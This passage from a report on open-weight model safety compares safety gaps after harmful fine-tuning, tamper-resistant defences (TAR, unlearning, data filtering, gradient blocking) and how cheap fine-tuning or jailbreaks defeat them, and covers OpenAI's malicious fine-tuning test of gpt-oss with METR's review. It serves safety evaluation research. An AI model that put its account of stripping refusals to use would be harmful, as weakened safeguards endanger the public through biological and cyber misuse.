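| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% | 53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 38% → 23% | −15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 50% → 53% | 3 |
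| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 32% → 74% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 16% → 78% | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 18% → 77% | 60 |

The smallest and largest Llama models look almost equally safe as released, scoring 1% and 3%. After fine-tuning, the smallest scores 33% and the largest 68%. A developer who tested only the released versions would have missed nearly all of this gap between the two models.

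Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This is broadly true in both families, but for different reasons. The larger Llama models have more knowledge, and fine-tuning also made most of them more compliant than the smaller ones. Among the Qwen models, the gap grew by about 20 points between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, mostly because the larger one refused more requests before fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it refused few requests to begin with and fine-tuning seems to have damaged it.

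A small gap can therefore be a bad sign. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model than the 70-billion version in the table, answered 39% of the dangerous biology requests before any fine-tuning. Its gap is only 34 points, yet after fine-tuning it scores 66%, slightly more than its successor. The gap alone would make the model with the weaker safeguards look safer. For an open release, the score after fine-tuning matters more than the gap because it shows roughly what other people can get the model to do.

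### Weaknesses of the measure

Lucky guesses inflate the accuracy figure. On a test with four choices, a model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest will get k + (1 − k)/4 of them right. Turning this around gives an estimate of what it knows:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model gets about 43% of the questions right without guessing, and 57% with guesses included. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the figures are 80% and 85%. The correction lowers effective capability after fine-tuning from 33% to 25% for the small model, but only from 68% to 64% for the large one. Guessing makes small models look more dangerous than they are, so correcting for it strengthens the finding that danger grows with size.

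Multiplying the two figures also assumes that a model's knowledge and willingness are unrelated. A model might comply most readily with requests it can't answer well, or the reverse. The small Llama model's accuracy is 57% and its compliance is 58%. If both figures applied to the same questions, the share it would both answer and get right could be anywhere from 15% to 57%, compared with the product of 33%. For the largest Llama model, the range is 65% to 80%.

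The accuracy figure comes from mostly harmless questions, while the compliance figure comes from dangerous ones. An AI judge decided whether the model complied. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will overstate the danger if models are worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones. They would prefer to grade answers to realistic dangerous requests against an expert's answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk.

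The measure can also understate the danger, because the result depends on how well the tester strips the safeguards. For Llama-3.1-8B, harmful fine-tuning gave a score of 53%, while editing the weights directly, without training, gave 73%. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, caution that the toolkit includes only these two methods and that its small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

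### Lost refusals, lost ability and added danger

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with a dangerous task but less able to do so. In the invented example, the loss of refusals alone would have raised effective capability from 3.5% to 66.5%, but a small loss of knowledge lowered that figure by 1.9 points, to 64.6%.

A model can lose more ability than a multiple-choice test shows. Dombrowski and colleagues had an AI judge rate open-ended answers to harmless trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 93% to 70% after harmful fine-tuning, although its accuracy in biology didn't change. The largest Llama model's score fell only from 97% to 92%. Directly editing the weights hardly affected the quality of answers in any of the models where it worked. The loss therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and it seems to be smaller in larger models.

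When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the loss of ability, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to anything but be of little use to a criminal. This was their main reason for discarding versions that had lost more than a tenth of their general score.

The quality of a model's answers can also change its harmfulness score, even when its refusal rate stays the same. After tampering, post-trained Llama 3 models refused about as often as the corresponding base models but usually scored as more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers.

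None of these experiments gives good evidence that fine-tuning adds dangerous ability. In the toolkit's tests of harmful fine-tuning, biology accuracy changed by no more than a point in nine of the ten models in the table and fell by more than a point in the tenth. This is unsurprising, since the training taught the models to comply but taught them very little biology. The results provide almost no information about what an attacker with good training material in a dangerous field could achieve. If extra training raised the invented model's accuracy from 68% to 80%, its effective capability would rise from 64.6% to 76%. A tester who had trained the model only to stop refusing would miss that 11.4-point increase.

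## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

If a safeguard survived any change an outsider could make to the weights, a developer could learn most of what it needed to know about modified versions by testing the released model. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards closer to this ideal. They usually report tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once.

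Developers who use such safeguards still need to run the tests, because they can only find out whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning by fine-tuning the model. The safeguards could improve the test results, perhaps enough to make an open release acceptable. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can be permanent. They argue that someone can undo any safeguard with enough data and fine-tuning, so the practical aim is to make removal burdensome.

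### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training prepares a model for users' prompts and takes no account of what happens if someone trains it again. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed preparing it for attacks on its weights as well. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats a loop:

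1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for harm, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the attack got.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving performance on harmless text.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × (average success of attacks that start from θ) + b × (loss of ordinary ability at θ)

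The constants a and b set the balance between the two aims. The second term matters because a model with random weights would resist tampering perfectly but be useless. The method can work only if many settings of the weights produce similar behavior before further training but respond to that training differently, so that the search can find one that resists tampering.

How Tamirisa and colleagues defined "success" made a large difference. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for the first few steps, but then the attack recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about the next word in dangerous text worked better and eventually held back the simulated attacks from start to finish. A tester who stopped after a few steps could have mistaken the first version for a strong defence.

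"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests models trained with its method, TAR, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not included in the training, and reports resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. On 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, TAR did far better than 12 other safeguards. However, that comparison averages over all the attacks, and an attacker needs only the one that works best.

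Outside evaluations were less favorable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested TAR with runs of up to 1,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both this study and the one by Che and colleagues found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. That judgment of TAR's resistance seems a little harsh, given how well it held up in the earlier table, but the loss of fluency is a serious drawback.

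Tse and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. The people who design a defence may report their results accurately and still overestimate its durability, because they didn't try the attack settings that break it. A developer who wants to rely on such a defence should have someone else choose the attacks.

### Unlearning

If unlearning really removed a model's knowledge of a subject, an attacker who trained away the refusals would get a willing but ignorant assistant.

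One of the stronger methods is circuit breaking, which appeared as Representation Rerouting in the earlier table of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The developer trains small add-on sets of weights so that hazardous text produces internal signals unrelated to the original ones, while the signals for harmless text stay much the same. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of the hazardous subject without affecting anything else.

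But fine-tuning can restore scrambled knowledge more easily than it can teach a model knowledge it lacks. Tse and colleagues write that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge rather than removing it, citing experiments by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Since those examples didn't teach the hazardous subject, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' own models, circuit breaking also quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless text that wasn't about biology.

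Casper and colleagues reviewed refusal training, unlearning and other defences that developers add after pre-training. Attackers have consistently undone leading methods, including some designed to resist tampering, within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best resistance outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps, whereas the defences' developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When a method withstands repeated fine-tuning, the model tends to lose general knowledge and fluency.

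Part of the gap between claims and retests comes from counting fine-tuning in different units, steps or examples, because one step usually uses several examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only about 313 steps. This difference doesn't explain the failures within dozens of steps, but it is a reason to check which unit a paper uses before comparing its headline figure with another's.

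### Filtering the pre-training data

A more direct approach is to keep the model from learning the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering that material out of the training data.

A word list flagged any document that contained at least two terms typical of hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. Other versions ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Each filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

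WMDP-Bio, the biology test that most of these studies use, is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, and also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The strict filter lowered the score from 43% to 35% on the remaining questions, and from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give, on the harder version. The average score on general tests fell by about half a point.

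O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. The team compared its study with ten earlier ones, in which the longest attacks ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps.

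This is the most encouraging result for any of the three approaches, but the 10,000-step figure comes from the inventors themselves, who accept that a better attack might succeed sooner. They cite some support from Lee and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing unwanted behaviour. Tse and colleagues cite a study by Maini and colleagues as evidence that filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning. But when O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of that study's models, the one trained without toxic and harmful text was only slightly more resistant than the other, and was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model can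 be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. A developer who filters out hazardous biology therefore still can't count on the model's refusals surviving fine-tuning.

### Ten thousand steps as a share of training compute

Ten thousand steps sounds like a great deal of training. For a model of unchanged size, though, the number of parameters cancels out of the earlier compute formula:

attack compute / training compute = (6 × parameters × fine-tuning tokens) / (6 × parameters × training tokens)

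= 305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The attack used about one eighteen-hundredth of the compute that went into training the model. Steps give a misleading impression because they differ so much in size:

| | Original training | Fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 131,000 | about 10,000 |
| Tokens per step | 4.2 million | about 30,000 |
| Total tokens | 550 billion | 305 million |

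The attack took nearly 8% as many steps as the original training, but it processed only as many tokens as about 73 of the original steps. If a model of the same size had been trained on more text, the attack's share would be even smaller. With 15 trillion training tokens, it would be 0.002% of the training compute.

The attacks are also cheap. O'Brien and colleagues say they took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Even if each run took that long, it would use 34 chip-hours, or roughly $70 to $100 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues' estimate of minutes and tens of dollars for thousands of steps is therefore about right on price but perhaps optimistic on time. By comparison, the contract for all the project's pre-training runs was worth $476,000.

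O'Brien and colleagues concede that their models withstood only a modest amount of training in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the shortage of good training data. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to get it. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

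Filtering a subject out of the training data would have an advantage over refusal training. Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to remove refusals can have the model itself write the training examples, but a model can't write accurate lessons on a subject it never learned. Nobody knows how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be, and a well-funded group might consider tens of thousands of dollars cheap. The shortage of good data also affects developers, who may overestimate the filter if they test it by fine-tuning the model on poor material.

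### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. The difference has several possible explanations.

The strictness of the filter may affect how durable the protection is. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed many harmless documents so that they would miss few hazardous ones. Casper and colleagues suspect that details like this affect how well filtering works, but outsiders can't make a precise comparison because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. The breadth of the subject may matter too. In the studies Casper and colleagues review, filtering out a whole field of science gave more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic.

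Model size could also matter. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. They might learn enough from a few papers the filter missed, or infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless material. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only 53% on the full biology test, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out.

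The two cases differ in the model, the training data, the filter and the attack, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. For now, a developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence about what a modified version of the model could do.

### Information supplied through search

If someone connects a model to a search tool and the tool returns a paper on a subject filtered out of the model's training data, the model can still use its general skills to find the answer in the text. Developers leave those skills intact on purpose because honest users need them.

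O'Brien and colleagues tested the defences with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology papers. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking did not, because that method also interferes with how a model processes hazardous text in its prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage, none of the defences worked.

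It isn't clear how much this weakness matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. But a model could save a novice a lot of time by explaining the paper. Filtering might make the model worse at finding the paper, since human experts search their own fields better than beginners do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Until there is one, a developer should test a filtered model with and without search.

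### Defences from 2026

Some newer proposals give up part of the openness of an open release. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, assume that the developer lets people train most of the weights but protects a small part that matters for safety. During fine-tuning, each example produces a gradient, a set of signals that tell the weights which way to move. Huang and colleagues insert a fixed layer near the end of the network to block the gradients from harmful examples, so that those examples teach the earlier layers nothing. The layer turns an internal signal h into

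(h W hᵀ) h

where W is a fixed table of numbers and hᵀ is h written as a column. Every term in this layer's gradient contains either hW or hWᵀ. If the developer chooses W so that both are zero for harmful examples, the gradient vanishes. In practice, the developer sets a threshold for how close to zero is close enough. A second added component restores the model's normal output.

In six combinations of model and data, harmful fine-tuning left the rate of successful attacks close to its pre-release level, although one dataset showed a clearer trade-off between safety and usefulness. But Huang and colleagues exclude any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected part. They also consider only supervised fine-tuning by an attacker with about one 80-gigabyte chip and 100 harmful examples. They assume that the developer already has harmful data similar to the attacker's.

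They justify the first exclusion by saying that such attacks cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That depends on how the developer protects the part, and they don't offer a finished method. Freezing it would be weak protection, because anyone who has the file and controls the training code can unfreeze it. Encryption might be stronger, but Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet shown encryption or hardware locks working for this purpose on frontier-sized models.

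Anthropic researchers took another approach in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the researchers tried to confine selected capabilities to separate modules during pre-training, so that a developer could withhold those modules at release. As with filtering, an outsider would then have nothing to unlock, but the developer could keep the full model for trusted users. The researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

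Defences against fine-tuning can also fail against attackers who don't fine-tune. Tamirisa and colleagues left jailbreak prompts out of their threat model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with recent open-weight safeguards against well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

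## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and trained both models to refuse dangerous requests, but it didn't rely on either safeguard once other people had the weights. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the larger model not to refuse, tried to make them as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and tested the results. Wallace and colleagues published an account of this work on the release date.

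OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is at High if it could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly raise the biological capability of open models, even if gpt-oss stayed below High.

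### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong post-training infrastructure and a large compute budget, and can collect data in the dangerous field. The company's documents also refer to low-resource actors, a description that fits this attacker only in comparison with a government or another large AI company.

The researchers had some advantages over this attacker. They trained with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its o-series reasoning models, and they could ask colleagues for the best settings. But they had to finish before the release date, a deadline an attacker wouldn't have.

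OpenAI does not seem to have published how much compute the malicious fine-tuning used. It reports that the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but the model card has no such figure for the fine-tuning and marks cost estimates for follow-up. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test used as much compute as the assumed attacker might. If the runs were small, they are weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

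### Two stages of training

The first stage produced the helpful-only copy described earlier, by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests.

In the second stage, OpenAI tried to make the model more skilled at biology and hacking. It trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser, because earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on tests of biological risk. It also trained that copy to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model had trailed human experts the most in early experiments. It trained a separate copy to solve hacking puzzles with a browser and a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer.

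### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI ran four main biology tests in-house:

- **Tacit knowledge** has multiple-choice questions on things that people mostly learn by working in the field.
- **Long-form questions** ask about the steps in creating a biological threat, and an AI model grades the answers against rubrics that experts helped to write.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it and the failed result, then asks how to fix it. OpenAI used 108 questions.
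- **TroubleshootingBench** does much the same with 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that nobody can find online.

Wallace and colleagues show the scores as charts. The percentages in the table are readings from those charts, so the decimals may be slightly off.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
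| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
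| Human experts | 63 or 80 | about 20 | 42 or 54 | 36.4 |

DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were leading open-weight models from Chinese companies. OpenAI's o3 was a closed model that the company had already judged to be below High. Where OpenAI reports two expert baselines, both are shown. On tacit knowledge, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' most common answers scored 80%.

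Nearly all of the gain on the long-form questions came from removing refusals. Browsing helped most with tacit knowledge, where it added 8.4 points. The extra biology training, meant to show what a determined attacker could add, raised the four scores by only 0.3 to 4.6 points. On the two troubleshooting tests, the fully trained version scored just 2 or 3 points above the model anyone could download.

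Differences that small could easily be chance. Wallace and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals and say that some are several points wide. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, a rough version is:

margin ≈ ±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On ProtocolQA, where p = 0.28 and n = 108, the margin is about 8.5 points. On TroubleshootingBench, where p = 0.26 and n = 52, it is about 12. Averaging over repeated attempts would narrow both somewhat. The 26-point gap between the trained gpt-oss and the higher expert figure on ProtocolQA is far too large to be noise. On TroubleshootingBench, the gap to the expert figure is only 10.7 points, within the rough margin.

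The trained gpt-oss was clearly behind o3 on ProtocolQA, by 11 points, and probably behind on TroubleshootingBench. The two scored about the same on the other tests. On tacit knowledge, gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper's text, but o3 is ahead in the chart and the model card. A one-point difference either way has no bearing on the release.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied harder tests on virology, particular pathogens, molecular biology methods and what the paper calls "world-class biology", meaning knowledge that few experts have. These scores are also percentages read from charts.

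| Model | Virology | Pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, extra biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
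| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, browsing | not shown | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

The extra biology training did not help on these tests. Three of the four scores were slightly lower than with browsing alone. On virology, the fully trained version scored lower than the version with only its refusals removed, although that test had just 101 questions.

The paper's statement that the trained gpt-oss "underperforms OpenAI o3" is true on average but not on every test. The model beat o3 on pathogens and narrowly beat it on molecular biology.

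The researchers included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool that runs a version of DeepSeek's R1, to estimate what an open model could do with web access. On world-class biology, the trained gpt-oss leads plain R1-0528 by 21 points but the Perplexity tool by only 5. Most of the apparent advance over the best open model probably came from giving only gpt-oss a browser.

SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. According to the model card, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than an ordinary R1-0528, but was less reliable and went into less depth than o3.

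### Majority voting and reduced biology data

An attacker can also use more compute after training, for instance by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. When Wallace and colleagues tried this on the tacit-knowledge questions, the score did not improve. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't help much when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, which tends to happen when it lacks a fact it needs.

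gpt-oss was pre-trained on much less biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability, yet the two scored about the same on biology tests. This null result is the evidence for the earlier remark that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment, because the models differ in other ways too. The researchers say that further pre-training on the documents OpenAI removed might raise the scores more than reinforcement learning did. They didn't try this, but an attacker with a large budget and suitable documents could.

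### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

OpenAI ran two kinds of test on the cybersecurity copy. In capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, the model has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The researchers had trained the copy on high-school and university challenges, so only the professional ones gave a fair result.

On those, training raised the score slightly, but by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. The trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3. Both comparisons use the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which can overstate how well the models would do in a real intrusion, where the attacker may not get 12 tries.

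The two changes that had done most in biology had little to offer here. The released gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained copy had a browser, but it didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. (The researchers had blocked sites with published solutions and saw no cheating.)

They also tried imitating successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. No such method added more than four points. Simply retrying looked more promising on paper. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the professional challenges:

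chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is below 1 if later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. If p is 5% and attempts are independent (α = 1), 28 attempts are enough to reach a 75% chance of success. With α = 0.5, it takes about 730. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. An attacker may need more than that, because the formula assumes that the model will eventually solve every puzzle, and there may be some it can't solve.

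Needing hundreds of attempts would deter a criminal trying to stay hidden on someone else's network. The researchers acknowledge that it would be much less of an obstacle for a well-funded group using its own computers to search public source code for flaws.

The other test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan an intrusion and carry out every step. No model solved any of them unaided. The paper reports some successes when the models received hints, but the model card says there were none. The unaided results suggest that gpt-oss lacked skills it would need to carry out an attack alone. They don't show whether it was better or worse than o3, because both scored zero.

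Many of the failures had little to do with security. The model gave up too early, wasted time on slow commands and mishandled its tools. More practice at hacking may not fix these faults, but better software around the model might. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software, and they cite studies in which more elaborate setups, with one agent delegating tasks to others, improved results. The cybersecurity scores therefore describe the tested setup well, but they are a less certain guide to how the same weights would perform in software built by an attacker.

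### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after malicious fine-tuning, because it did no better overall than o3, which was itself below High. Other open models already scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

The conclusion about High capability depends heavily on ProtocolQA. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect test of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. ProtocolQA does measure something the other tests missed, but if a model must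 pass every test to count as High, adding a test makes a High rating less likely. It therefore isn't obvious that keeping ProtocolQA was the cautious choice.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not published what a model must score to count as High. On the tacit-knowledge test, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 76%, between the baselines of 63% and 80%, so whether that score counts as High depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold. The model card also labels the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while the paper labels it as the 80th-percentile expert's score.

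The case that gpt-oss added little marginal risk is stronger, even though OpenAI didn't treat the models equally. It didn't fine-tune the rival open models for harm, and it tested R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without browsing on its own biology tests. As Wallace and colleagues say, most of these differences favour gpt-oss. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have looked like less of an advance.

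Even so, the fine-tuned gpt-oss outscored every open rival shown, including the Perplexity tool, on six of the eight biology tests, with leads of about 1 to 7 points. No single lead is convincing given the noise and the unequal treatment, but together they are consistent with the paper's statement that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities".

The result also depended partly on timing. R1-0528 was the main open model in the comparison at first. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If the company had finished earlier, the same scores might have supported a different conclusion. The researchers say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, and they think even small open models could reach High if progress continues.

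Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and retrain. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the Chinese models in the comparison are considerably larger. Two models with the same biology score may not pose the same risk if many more people can run and retrain one of them. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they didn't measure.

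The Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this ability without maliciously fine-tuning the model to improve it. The researchers argued that ordinary training had already included so much software engineering that extra training would reveal little. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the released model scored 62.4% and o3 scored 69.1%. The argument is plausible, and the unsuccessful cybersecurity training gives it some support, but it remains an assumption.

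The least certain part of the study is why the biology training achieved so little. gpt-oss may have been near the limit of what fine-tuning could give it, or the training may have been too weak to reach that limit. The researchers say their datasets were fairly small and did not cover all the necessary skills. For instance, the data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A good attacker might have done better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that removing refusals from gpt-oss would not have produced a High model than it is that additional training could not have produced one.

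The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version no longer said that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues wrote there that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The evidence supports this part of the case best.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on the method before the release. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. It then met the researchers to ask questions.

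METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about drawing out more of the model's ability, six proposed additional tests, one suggested a safeguard, and three asked for information. It marked six as highly urgent. It wanted OpenAI to:

- check that the ProtocolQA results were robust;
- train the model on biology material more like ProtocolQA;
- show how scores changed as the model used more compute to answer;
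- spell out the attacker's assumed compute, skill and data;
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability;
- publish clear criteria for High.

In response to the review, OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, fixed it and retested all the models. It also added the practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures. METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

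METR considers all but one of its six urgent requests fulfilled, the exception being its request for clear criteria. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits fixed before the tests. It did not reveal the limits, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Pre-registration is useful because it stops a company from changing its limits after seeing the scores, but here outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the limits did not change.

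OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data, which ruled out long training runs and slow collection of expert material. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. One such actor in METR's example is a biology start-up, not necessarily a malicious one, that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which other people could develop further.

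METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process didn't alter its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request METR made one material change, removing a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The reference had appeared in METR's discussion of the thresholds, on which the two organisations still disagreed.

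OpenAI has kept the maliciously fine-tuned models and their training data private, to avoid showing attackers how to do the same. Other researchers can fine-tune the public gpt-oss weights, but no outside group seems to have published a replication of the full test.

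## How large the evaluation budget should be relative to training compute

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows what a developer can test before an open release, but not how much compute such a test needs. One way to set the amount is to tie it to the size of the training run:

evaluation fraction = compute spent on pre-release evaluation / training compute

A developer that trains a model for 1 million chip-hours and tests it for 10,000 has an evaluation fraction of 1%. A fraction is easy to state and fairly easy to check, which makes it attractive for a company policy or a regulation. But it depends on what the developer counts as training, and it isn't directly related to how much compute an attacker could use.

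### A fraction of what?

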